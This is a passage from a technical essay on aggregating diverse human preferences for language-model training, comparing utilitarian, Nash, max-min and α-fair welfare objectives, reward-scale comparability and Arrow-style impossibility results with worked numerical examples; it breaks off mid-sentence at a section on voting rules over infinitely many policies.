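Asking more questions does not help if each goes to a different person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, using populations split into two opposite camps. Suppose that in one city half the people want formal answers, half want casual ones, and nobody cares much about length. In another city, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares much about formality. Every comparison splits 50-50 in both cities, so asking each person for one comparison cannot distinguish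 them, even though a fair compromise is an answer of medium formality in the first city and medium length in the second.

Two comparisons from each person are enough to tell the cities apart. Everyone first chooses between a long formal answer and a short casual one, then between a short formal answer and a long casual one. In the first city, people choose by formality, so each person picks the formal answer both times or the casual answer both times. In the second, people choose by length, so each person picks one formal and one casual answer. Each comparison splits evenly in both cities, so the difference shows up only in how each person's two choices are related.

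The general result has the same logic. Let θ be a person's weights on the features, and let q be the difference in features between two responses, so that the person picks the first response when θ·q ≥ 0. If the questions point in random directions, then

E_q[ 1{θ·q ≥ 0} · q ] = c·θ

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the person picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and c is a known constant. Averaging over many people, with one question each, gives the average θ and therefore the response with the highest average reward. To find out how widely rewards vary, we need the average of θ multiplied by itself, and that requires two answers from the same person.

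Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of θ, and therefore the value of any welfare objective. One comparison per person is also enough if people report whether their preference exceeds a set strength, for almost every choice of that strength. The guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that researchers can produce pairs of responses that differ in any direction.

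They also assume that everyone's θ has the same length, which rules out a population in which some people care more than others about everything. This assumption explains an apparent conflict with earlier results. Halpern and colleagues show that win rates cannot in general identify the response with the highest average reward, and bounds on distortion quantify how much average reward can be lost as a result.

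Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reach the same negative result for people who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes their remedy as ternary feedback, meaning preferences among three responses. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), study people who pick the best of three. Halpern and colleagues report that such choices identify their model essentially fully if its structure meets certain conditions.

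A third option helps because two groups of people can both split evenly on every pair but differ in how often each response is the favourite. If all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common, every pair splits evenly and each response is the favourite of a third of the people. Now suppose that A and B are nearly identical, half the people prefer C to both, and the rest prefer both to C. Every pair can still split evenly, but C is the favourite of half the people, and A and B are each the favourite of a quarter.

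Some of this information is easy to keep. Each ranking by an InstructGPT contractor already supplied several comparisons from the same person, and an anonymous ID for each labeler would link comparisons across rankings. Letting people report no preference might also help, since disagreement in the data can come from forced choices as well as from lasting differences (*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, 2026). *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to choose, which can indicate how strong their preferences are.

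### Average reward without any labels

A developer who wants only the utilitarian objective needs just the average reward function, not a separate one for each person. However, fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's pooled comparisons does not generally recover that average. Aouad and colleagues show that, if the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's θ, with less weight on people who choose more consistently. Someone who picks their preferred response 98 percent of the time gets about a twelfth of the weight of someone who does so 60 percent of the time.

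Their alternative, the sign estimator, assumes that tastes are symmetric about the average, so any departure from the average is as common as its opposite. If two responses have the same average reward, the people who favor one balance those who favor the other, and the comparisons split 50-50. If one response has a higher average reward, it wins more than half. The majority's choice on each pair therefore shows which response has the higher average reward, but the size of the majority does not show how much higher it is.

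The sign estimator therefore ignores the percentages and finds the reward function that misorders the fewest observed choices. With enough data, it recovers the ordering of responses by average reward. If rewards are linear, it recovers the direction of the average θ but not its length. The direction determines which policies KL-penalised training can produce, but not which value of β produces each one. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

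Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on their 200 simulated people, whom they based on long interviews with real people. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average θ was 63 degrees for the pooled fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 12 to 8 percent. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can work when its symmetry assumption doesn't hold exactly. It also did better than the clustering algorithm, even though that algorithm used data on who made each comparison.

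The assumption fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose a response's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's for 70 percent of people and 3 lower for the other 30 percent. Its average reward is then 0.2 lower, but people still prefer it in about 53 percent of comparisons, so both the pooled fit and the sign estimator rank it higher. The sign estimator also cannot be used for the Nash or max-min objective, because it does not estimate how rewards vary around the average.

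## What do the utilitarian, Nash and max-min objectives choose, and what does each give up?

Once a developer has a reward function for each group, any policy can be described by the list of returns it gives them. A welfare objective turns that list into one number, and the developer looks for the policy with the highest number. If group i makes up a share w_i of the population, the three most common objectives are:

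- Utilitarian: maximise Σ_i w_i · J_i
- Nash: maximise Π_i J_i^(w_i), or equivalently Σ_i w_i · log J_i
- Max-min: maximise the lowest J_i

The weights come from the number of people in each group. With 80 people in one group and 20 in another, the utilitarian sum and the Nash product each include J₁ 80 times and J₂ 20 times. Group size doesn't affect the max-min objective, because the lowest return is the same however many people share it.

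### One example, three answers

Suppose group 1 is 80 percent of the population and group 2 is 20 percent. There is one state and three actions. Action X gives the groups returns of (1, 0), Y gives (0, 1), and Z is a compromise that gives (0.7, 0.4).

The population average is 0.8 for X, 0.64 for Z and 0.2 for Y, so the utilitarian policy always chooses X and group 2 gets nothing. X has the highest average whenever group 1 is more than 57 percent of the population.

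The Nash objective never leaves a group with zero return when some policy gives every group a positive return, because a single zero makes the product zero. If the policy chooses Z with probability p and X otherwise, the returns are J₁ = 1 − 0.3p and J₂ = 0.4p. The sum 0.8·log J₁ + 0.2·log J₂ is highest at p = ⅔, which gives returns of (0.8, 0.267).

Max-min mixes some Y with Z, because "always Z" gives group 2 only 0.4. Shifting probability q from Z to Y helps group 2 and hurts group 1, so the best mix is the one that gives both groups the same amount, where 0.7(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.6q. The solution is about 77 percent Z and 23 percent Y, which gives each group 0.538.

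If group 2 shrinks to 1 percent of the population, the utilitarian policy is still X. The Nash policy gives group 2 a return of 0.013, and max-min still gives it 0.538. If the groups are the same size, the utilitarian policy is Z, the Nash policy gives (0.583, 0.5), and max-min again gives both groups 0.538.

### From the sum to the minimum

The three objectives belong to one family, called isoelastic or α-fair welfare. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take it from research on sharing bandwidth in computer networks. With population weights, it is

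W_α = Σ_i w_i · J_i^(1−α) / (1 − α)

with log J_i in place of the fraction when α = 1. Setting α = 0 gives the utilitarian objective and α = 1 the Nash objective. As α goes to infinity, the best policy approaches the max-min one.

The number α sets an exchange rate between people. A small gain for someone whose return is J counts in proportion to J^(−α). Suppose one person has half the return of another. A small gain for the worse-off person counts the same as one for the better-off person at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1, four times as much at α = 2, and 1,024 times as much at α = 10. In the 80–20 example, the family gives these policies:

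| α | Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | always X | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 74% X, 26% Z | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.76 |
| 1 (Nash) | 33% X, 67% Z | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.69 |
| 2 | always Z | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 83% Z, 17% Y | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| ∞ (max-min) | 77% Z, 23% Y | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.54 |

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) describe the same family as power means, with p = 1 − α. They note that for every p below 1 it satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, which means that moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, raises welfare. Such transfers don't change the utilitarian objective, and they raise the max-min objective only when they help the worst-off person.

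Max-min ignores everyone but the worst-off, so it can rate two policies as equal even when one is better for everyone else. Suppose a third group gets 0.2 whatever the model does. Every policy that gives the first two groups at least 0.2 is then equally good under max-min, including policies that are worse for both of them than some alternative. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) therefore lists max-min as failing Pareto optimality. The usual fix is leximin, which compares policies by the worst-off person, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. In this example, it gives the first two groups 0.538 each. Leximin gives up continuity, because even the smallest gain for the worst-off person outranks any loss to people above them.

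Generalised Gini welfare is another family of objectives that ranges from the sum to the minimum. It sorts people from lowest return to highest and takes a weighted sum of their returns, with weights that fall as returns rise. Equal weights give the utilitarian objective, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives max-min.

When four people are in group 1 and one is in group 2, the policy that maximises Gini welfare depends on the weights. With weights in the ratio 16:8:4:2:1, from worst-off to best-off, the best policy is "always Z". With 5:4:3:2:1, it is "always X", so an objective that favours the worse-off can still leave the minority with nothing. The isoelastic family gives group 2 something at every α above 0. Gini welfare is piecewise linear, so in this example its best policy jumps from always choosing one option to always choosing another as the weights change, while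 the isoelastic policy mostly changes gradually with α.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known argument for adding up returns. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the aggregation theorem in terms of lotteries over outcomes. It has three conditions:

1. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so society ranks them by the average of some score.
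2. Each person's ranking obeys the same axioms.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The proof for policies is short. A lottery over policies averages their occupancy measures, so condition 1 makes society's score linear in the occupancy measure. Each J_i is also linear in it, so condition 2 holds. By condition 3, two policies that give everyone the same returns must have the same score, so the score depends on the policy only through J₁, …, J_n. Because the score is linear, it equals c₁J₁ + … + c_nJ_n plus a constant, and condition 3 also allows every c_i to be positive.

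This is a strong result because none of its conditions involves adding rewards. Aouad and colleagues cite it as their reason for treating the population's average reward as the target. But the theorem does not determine the weights c_i. Harsanyi used a second argument to support equal weights, imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. In the example, this observer would value X at 0.8 because they would have an 80 percent chance of being in group 1. Equal weights also require everyone's rewards to be on the same scale, which is a separate problem.

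The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe which gambles people would accept. Group 2 values Z at 0.4, which means its members are indifferent between Z for certain and a 40 percent chance of Y with X otherwise. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that this does not show how much good Z does them, so a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity before decision theory supplied a way to measure it, so Harsanyi did not confuse two things. If that is right, the dispute is about words, but a developer still has to decide whether willingness to gamble is the right measure of what people stand to lose.

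Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the theorem holds when everyone uses the same probabilities and fails when probabilities differ from person to person. The standard model of policy aggregation avoids this problem by giving everyone the same transition rule, but the problem does arise when people prefer different medical advice because they disagree about what the treatment will do.

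The main complaint about the utilitarian objective is that it neglects minorities, as when group 2 gets nothing from X. Its defenders can answer that the sum reflects how much people care. If group 2 valued Z at more than 1.2 instead of 0.4, the utilitarian policy would be Z, even though group 2 is outnumbered four to one. This helps a minority with unusually strong preferences, but not one that loses on every question and whose preferences are about as strong as everyone else's.

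In some problems these objectives do not conflict. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems such as taxi fleets, where a platform assigns work to many participants. If the participants are interchangeable, the platform can take a policy with the highest total return and randomly reassign the participants' roles. The total stays the same and everyone's expected return becomes equal, so the result is also best under every concave objective that treats participants symmetrically. People with different reward functions are not interchangeable, so this argument does not apply to them.

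### Nash's bargain and its zero point

The product of returns comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two people who can cooperate in various ways would accept as fair. Each person's utility is zero at the outcome without cooperation, and lotteries over deals are allowed. Nash required that no available deal be better for both people than the chosen one, and that both get the same utility if the situation is symmetric. He also required that the chosen deal stay the same when unchosen options are removed or when the units of either person's utility change.

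These conditions single out the deal with the highest product of utilities. If we choose units so that this deal becomes (1, 1), no available deal can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal with (1, 1) would give a higher product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetric region bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole region were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable deals doesn't change this choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

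Mandal and Gan prove a similar result for policies. They require Pareto optimality, continuity and anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter who holds which reward function. They also require the ranking of any two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's returns under them. If every state has at least four actions, the only objective that meets these conditions is the product of people's returns, or one that ranks policies the same way.

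Only the condition on ratios rules out the utilitarian objective, which meets the other three. It is also the easiest condition to doubt, because it implies that raising one person's return from 0.01 to 0.02 exactly makes up for cutting another's from 0.8 to 0.4.

Mandal and Gan also show that with n people, the Nash policy gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get under max-min. At the best product, moving slightly towards another policy π′ cannot raise the sum of the logarithms, which means that

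Σ_i J_i(π′) / J_i(π_Nash) ≤ n

Since no term is negative, no single term can exceed n. The guarantee is weak for large populations, and in some constructed cases someone gets barely more than the guaranteed amount.

The main weakness of the Nash objective is that it relies on ratios of rewards, which only make sense if zero reward has a definite meaning. In the 80–20 example, each group's zero is its worst action. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards changes nobody's preferences, but the actions now give (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0.7, 1.4). The Nash policy becomes "always X", which gives group 2 the outcome it likes least. The max-min policy also becomes "always X", because group 2 no longer looks worse off than group 1 under X.

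Xu et al. and Zhong et al. both add a constant to returns to keep them positive, which moves the Nash policy towards the utilitarian one. In the example, adding 0.1 to both groups' returns lowers what group 2 gets under the Nash objective from 0.267 to 0.213, and adding 0.5 or more lowers it to zero.

Nash set zero at the outcome without an agreement. For a language model, that could be the return under the reference policy, so that the objective multiplies the groups' gains from preference training. If the reference policy chooses X, Y and Z equally often, its returns are (0.567, 0.467), and the Nash policy becomes 87 percent Z and 13 percent Y, with returns of (0.611, 0.476). Group 2 does much better than before, and neither group is worse off than it was without training. But this makes the reference policy the starting point for negotiation, and nobody chose it for its fairness. If it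 had already favoured group 1, the agreement would have too.

### Priority to the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but he reached a different conclusion from Harsanyi. As Mongin and Pivato explain, Rawls rejected using any probabilities to represent this ignorance, including equal ones for every position. Someone who cannot say how likely they are to be in group 2 has reason to compare policies by their worst position, and so to prefer 0.538 for everyone to a chance of getting 0. This argument applies less naturally to a developer who knows roughly how large the groups are.

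Sen, who partly endorsed Rawls's egalitarian objections to utilitarianism, gave a reason for giving priority to the worst off that does not depend on people being ignorant of their own position. A disabled person may get less welfare from each extra dollar than other people do. Maximizing total welfare then means giving the money to others, so the disabled person gets fewer dollars as well as less welfare from each one. A model trained to maximize total reward can likewise neglect a group whose needs are hard to meet, because effort spent on other groups raises the total faster.

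*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that looking only at the worst case leads to absurd choices. Someone living in New York would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was. The rule also gives bad results when choosing between people. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Max-min would give the drug to the second patient, who is worse off.

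Policies can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are only two actions. The first is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, and the second is worth 0 to group 1 and 0.05 to group 2, so group 2 gets little from anything the model does. Max-min chooses the first action less than 5 percent of the time. Compared with always choosing the first action, this lowers group 1's return from 1 to 0.048 and raises group 2's from 0 to 0.048. The Nash policy for the 80–20 population chooses the first action 80 percent of the time.

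Rawls accepted such implications. On this view, passing over one person because another would benefit more treats the first merely as a means, which Kant had forbidden. Harsanyi replied that denying people a resource they had no prior claim to does not treat them merely as a means, and that if it did, max-min would treat the majority that way. His reply seems right, at least for the allocation of a model's behaviour. Max-min is easier to defend when the worst-off face grave harm, as in Mandal and Gan's example of vaccine distribution, where vulnerable people have an urgent need. In milder cases, a finite α still gives priority to the worst-off but limits how much others can lose for a given gain to them.

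### Before or after the coin lands

Under the Nash and max-min objectives, a developer also has to decide whether to average over random outcomes before or after applying the objective. Averaging first gives the *welfare of expected returns*, W(E[returns]), while applying the objective to each outcome first gives the *expected welfare*, E[W(returns)]. The two are equal under the utilitarian objective.

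The two groups with opposite tastes both value the compromise B at 0.4. A coin toss between A and C gives each group 0.5 on average, so it beats B under both the Nash and max-min objectives if we compute welfare from expected returns. But one group gets 0 however the coin lands, so the toss has an expected welfare of 0 under both objectives. B's expected welfare is 0.4, so it wins by that measure.

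Either choice means giving up one of Harsanyi's conditions. Under the welfare of expected returns, "always A" and "always C" are equally bad, and a coin toss between them is better than either. This violates expected utility theory, which makes a lottery between two equally good options as good as either one. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on these grounds in 1967, because tossing a coin for something that only one person can have seems fairer than handing it to one of them. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, proved a variant of the theorem that allows for this kind of fairness. Expected welfare satisfies expected utility theory but can violate condition 3. Here it selects B, although both groups prefer the coin toss.

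Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about whether to use expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare because they don't want to count a policy as fair when it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. Much depends on how often the system draws an action at random, since outcomes even out over many draws. In the 80–20 example, the Nash policy of one-third X and two-thirds Z gives group 2 close to 0.267 over a long run if the system draws an action at every step. If the system draws once and keeps the result, group 2 has a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. Both versions have the same occupancy measure, so the welfare of their expected returns is also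 the same.

Expected welfare is also harder to maximise, because the best action may depend on who has done well so far. For example, an assistant that shops for a household may have to remember whose favourite dessert it bought last week. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare. In their proof, each step gives one indivisible item to one person, so finding the best policy would solve an allocation problem already known to be hard. The welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because it is concave on the occupancy polytope.

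For language models, the ease of computation is reversed. Park and colleagues combine everyone's rewards for each response into a single reward, which ordinary preference training can then maximise. Their formula, written with equal weights and a parameter λ > 0, is

r(x,y) = −(1/λ) · log( (1/n) · Σ_i exp(−λ·r_i(x,y)) )

Small values of λ give approximately the average reward, and large values give approximately the lowest. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards does not change the best policy, an advantage over the Nash objective. But the formula judges each response separately, so it is a form of expected welfare. Without a KL penalty, the best policy does not alternate between A and C if B has a higher combined reward.

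### Fair on average or fair on every prompt

A language model's return is an average over prompts as well as responses, so a policy can be fair overall without being fair on any one topic. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half are about law, and the model can answer each prompt the way group 1 likes or the way group 2 likes. On coding prompts, group 1 gets a reward of 1 from its preferred answer, and group 2 gets 0.5 from its own. On legal prompts, group 1 gets 0.5 and group 2 gets 1. Each group gets 0 from the other's preferred answer.

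With a max-min objective applied to the overall averages, the model uses group 1's preferred style on coding and group 2's on law, and each group gets 0.5. Applying max-min to each prompt separately rules out such trades between topics, even though they benefit both groups. The model then has to mix the two styles on every prompt, and each group gets only ⅓.

Under those trades, members of group 1 who ask only legal questions always get an answer they value at 0, and they don't benefit when other members do well on coding. The balance between the groups also depends on the mix of prompts. If legal questions rise to 80 percent after the model's release, the policy that was fair on average gives group 1 a return of 0.2 and group 2 a return of 0.8, while the policy that was fair on every prompt still gives both groups ⅓.

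## Can different people's rewards be put on one scale?

The utilitarian and max-min objectives compare one person's return with another's, which makes sense only if both returns are in the same units. A person's choices don't reveal the units of their return.

### Units that make no difference to one person

Suppose a person's reward function changes from R to aR + b, where a is positive. Because an occupancy measure adds up to 1, the return of every policy changes from J to aJ + b. The person still ranks all policies in the same order, so their best policy is the same. Alamdari and colleagues point out that anyone who infers a reward function from a person's behaviour therefore can't tell R from aR + b. (With a KL penalty, size matters even for one person, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.)

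The collective policy can change, however. In the earlier example, group 1 is 80 percent of the population and group 2 is 20 percent, and the returns are (1, 0) from action X, (0, 1) from Y and (0.7, 0.4) from Z. If we multiply group 2's rewards by a positive number k, its preferences stay the same, but the population average becomes 0.8 for X, 0.56 + 0.08k for Z and 0.2k for Y. The utilitarian policy is then X for k below 3, Z for k between 3 and about 4.67, and Y for higher k.

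Rescaling has the opposite effect on the max-min policy. Doubling group 2's rewards (k = 2) makes that group look better off, so the policy moves towards group 1 and becomes 91 percent Z and 9 percent X. In its original units, group 2's return falls from 0.538 to 0.364. Halving group 2's rewards instead raises its return to 0.7.

The Nash policy stays the same, because every policy's weighted product changes by the same factor, k^0.2. The isoelastic family includes all three cases. Multiplying J₂ by k has the same effect as multiplying group 2's population weight by k^(1−α). Doubling group 2's rewards therefore doubles its weight at α = 0, has no effect at α = 1, and halves its weight at α = 2.

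The Nash objective is sensitive to the zero point instead, as the earlier example of adding 1 to group 2's rewards showed. Max-min is sensitive to both the scale and the zero point.

| Change to the rewards | Utilitarian policy | Nash policy | Max-min policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one group's rewards by a positive number | can change | same | can change |
| Add a constant to one group's rewards | same | can change | can change |
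| Multiply everyone's rewards by the same positive number | same | same | same |
| Add the same constant to everyone's rewards | same | can change | same |

Alamdari and colleagues tested how much scale matters in a simulation of a system that can inspect one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five people cared about a different warehouse and lost reward when an incident happened there. The researchers multiplied each person's losses by a random factor. To measure inequality, they rescaled each person's return to run from 0 (that person's worst policy) to 1 (their best) and computed the Gini index, which is 0 when all returns are equal. The index was 0.44 for the utilitarian policy, which almost ignored one person, and 0.29 for the max-min policy. The lowest index among the rules that disregard scale was 0.02.

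This comparison assumes that the random factors are meaningless. If they measured how much each person stood to lose, a utilitarian would defend neglecting whoever had least at stake. The rewards here were losses, so a larger factor made a person look worse off and led the max-min policy to favour them more. Positive rewards would reverse this effect.

### The scale that Bradley-Terry fitting imposes

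Reward models trained on comparisons have a unit, although nobody chose it for comparing people. In the version of the Bradley-Terry model that Aouad and colleagues use, a person adds a random error to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total. The model assumes that these errors are equally large for everyone, and their size sets the unit. If one person's errors are actually twice as large as another's, this cannot be seen directly in the fit, and that person's rewards come out half as large.

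Suppose two groups care equally about the difference between two responses. The first group reads carefully and picks its preferred response 88 percent of the time. The second is in a hurry, or reading in a second language, and does so 73 percent of the time. Separate reward models give the first group a reward gap of 2 and the second a gap of 1. A utilitarian objective then counts the careful group's preference twice as heavily. A single pooled model partly offsets this, because it gives less weight to people who choose consistently.

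One argument that this unit is fair goes back to Francis Edgeworth, who suggested in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice is a common unit for comparing people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) develop his suggestion in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. Bradley-Terry rewards use a similar unit, since two gaps are equal when people detect them equally often. But how often people notice a difference doesn't show how much they care about it. An experienced programmer may reliably spot which of two pieces of code is safer when a novice who depends on the code can't, though that doesn't mean the novice has less at stake.

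### Running everyone's returns from 0 to 1

An alternative is to rescale each person's returns so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1:

Ĵ_i(π) = (J_i(π) − min J_i) / (max J_i − min J_i)

If R becomes aR + b, both a and b cancel out. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) propose adding up utilities after this rescaling. In the X-Y-Z example, the returns already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism chooses X. It still chooses X if someone multiplies group 2's rewards by 4 before the rescaling.

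Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a similar idea to reach a different solution from Nash's. They showed that four axioms single out one solution for two people. It gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could get over having no deal, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If both groups get 0 without a deal, this solution gives each group 0.538 in the X-Y-Z example, the same as max-min. Doubling group 2's rewards would change the max-min policy but not the Kalai-Smorodinsky policy.

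The main argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that people should not lose when their opportunities improve. Suppose two equally large groups can get returns of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any mixture of these. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose (0.75, 0.75). Now add an action with returns of (1, 0.7). For any given return to group 1, group 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash policy always takes the new action, which lowers group 2's return from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution mixes the new action with group 2's favorite, (0, 1), and gives both groups 0.769.

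A serious weakness of rescaling is that an action nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose we add an action W to the X-Y-Z example, with returns of (−3, 0). Both groups rank W last, though group 2 is indifferent between W and X. Group 1's returns now run from −3 to 1, so on the new scale it values X at 1, Z at 0.925 and Y at 0.75. The population average is 0.80 for X, 0.82 for Z and 0.80 for Y, so relative utilitarianism switches from X to Z. If we apply max-min to the rescaled returns, group 1's return in its original units falls from 0.538 to 0.226. Group 1 does worse in both cases because it strongly dislikes W, even though nobody would choose W.

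A language model can produce almost any text, so the worst policy might be one that answers every prompt with abuse. Nobody would release such a model, but how much each group hates it would still affect how much that group's other preferences count. Developers could instead measure each group's range of rewards over a shorter list of plausible responses, but then whoever writes the list influences how much each group counts.

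The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids this problem at the bottom of the scale, since its zero is the outcome without a deal. The top of the scale can still depend on actions that go unused. In the X-Y-Z example, the solution mixes Y and Z and never uses X. But if X becomes unavailable, the most group 1 could get falls from 1 to 0.7, and the solution changes from (0.538, 0.538) to (0.438, 0.625).

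Giving everyone's returns the same range is also open to an ethical objection, because people with equal ranges can have unequal stakes. Someone whose returns vary only between 0.500 and 0.501 counts as much as someone whose livelihood depends on the model's answers. Alamdari and colleagues leave out people who are indifferent between all policies, since their range is zero, but anyone with a slight preference counts in full. List describes a related problem with expensive tastes. If one person is happy with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, it is not obvious that fairness requires treating their satisfaction as equal.

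### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

No rescaling method can avoid all such problems. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive collective ranking. Arrow asked for four properties:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
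- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule has all four. Arrow used only rankings because, in his words, "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Reward functions also show how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but Amartya Sen proved that the theorem still holds for them if the rule has to ignore each person's scale and zero point. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains that comparisons between people do remove the impossibility, even if they show only who is better off and not by how much.

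The proof is short if we take Arrow's theorem as given. Suppose a person values X at 1 and Z at 0.7. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 6 turns these numbers into 4 and 1, which the rule must treat as the same information. A suitable positive multiplier and constant can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. If independence limits the rule to people's values for X and Z, it can use only which of the two each person prefers. The rule therefore depends only on people's rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

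Arrow and Sen both assumed that people could have any ranking, but returns on the occupancy polytope allow only some rankings. For example, nobody can rank an equal mixture of two policies above both of them. According to Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that, with a slightly stronger Pareto condition, Sen's result still holds when the options form a convex set with at least two dimensions and each person's utility is linear on it. The triangle of lotteries over X, Y and Z is such a set, and so is any larger occupancy polytope.

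Weakening independence a little does not remove the impossibility. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, let the collective ranking of lotteries over a set of options depend on people's full preferences among lotteries over those options. With three options, these preferences show whether someone's middle option is closer to their best or their worst. They also required the collective ranking to obey expected utility theory and a continuity condition, and again found an impossibility when there are at least four options.

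### What each method gives up

The utilitarian and max-min objectives satisfy all four of Arrow's conditions, restated for returns, by using comparisons between people. The utilitarian objective needs a common unit, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, but people's zero points can differ. Max-min depends on who is worse off, so both the unit and the zero point matter.

The Nash objective needs no common unit, but each person's returns must have a meaningful zero and cannot be negative. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied continuous rules that satisfy the Pareto condition and don't depend on each person's unit, though they may depend on each person's zero. The only such rules are weighted products when returns cannot be negative, and dictatorships when they can. The Nash objective therefore needs something like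 the constant that Zhong and colleagues add to keep rewards positive.

Relative utilitarianism and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution don't depend on scale or zero point, so they give up independence, as the examples with W and X show. Dhillon and Mertens accept this. A person's ranking of two options can't show how strongly they prefer one to the other, so any measure of strength based on preferences alone has to involve other options. They therefore weaken independence, mainly by letting the collective ranking respond to strength of preference. They derive relative utilitarianism from this weakened axiom and weakened versions of Arrow's other axioms.

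Measuring the Nash objective from the reference policy also removes each person's zero point, but it gives up independence, because the comparison between two policies then depends on how people value a third. The Borda count uses only rankings and also gives up independence, so adding a clumsy copy of one answer could reverse the order of two existing answers.

Nash learning from human feedback does not assume transitivity, since the majority preferences it uses can form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt prove that, without transitivity, exactly one rule satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats everyone equally, and its best options are the maximal lotteries. But their theorem requires people to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome. Suppose someone values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. If they judge by expected return, they prefer B to a lottery with a two-thirds chance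 of A and a one-third chance of C, which is worth 0.67. Brandl and Brandt's condition requires the opposite preference, because the lottery beats B two times out of three. The theorem therefore does not cover people who judge policies by expected return.

### How exact the comparison has to be

We can compare people's utilities without putting them all on one precise scale. Sen calls this partial comparability and gives the example of Emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of all the other Romans. He argues that a limited amount of comparability is often enough to reach a decision.

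In the X-Y-Z example, a developer might be confident that group 2's true rewards are between 0.5 and 2.5 times the estimates. The utilitarian policy is X throughout that range, so a more exact scale would not change it. The same uncertainty matters much more under max-min, where group 2's return in the original units could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.31, depending on the scale.

Developers could also compare people's resources, or what people are able to do, instead of how well a model satisfies their preferences. List notes that such comparisons may be less morally problematic. For a language model, that might mean recording how often each group gets a correct answer or finishes its task. These measures have a natural zero and a common unit, but they leave out much of what people care about when they choose between two answers.

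## How can a voting rule choose among infinitely many policies?

Voting rules use only rankings, so the units and zero point of each person's reward function can't affect the result. But rules such as the Borda count require counting places in a ranking, which doesn't work with infinitely many policies. Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of sets of policies instead of counting the policies in them.

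### Volume in place of rank

For each person i, let

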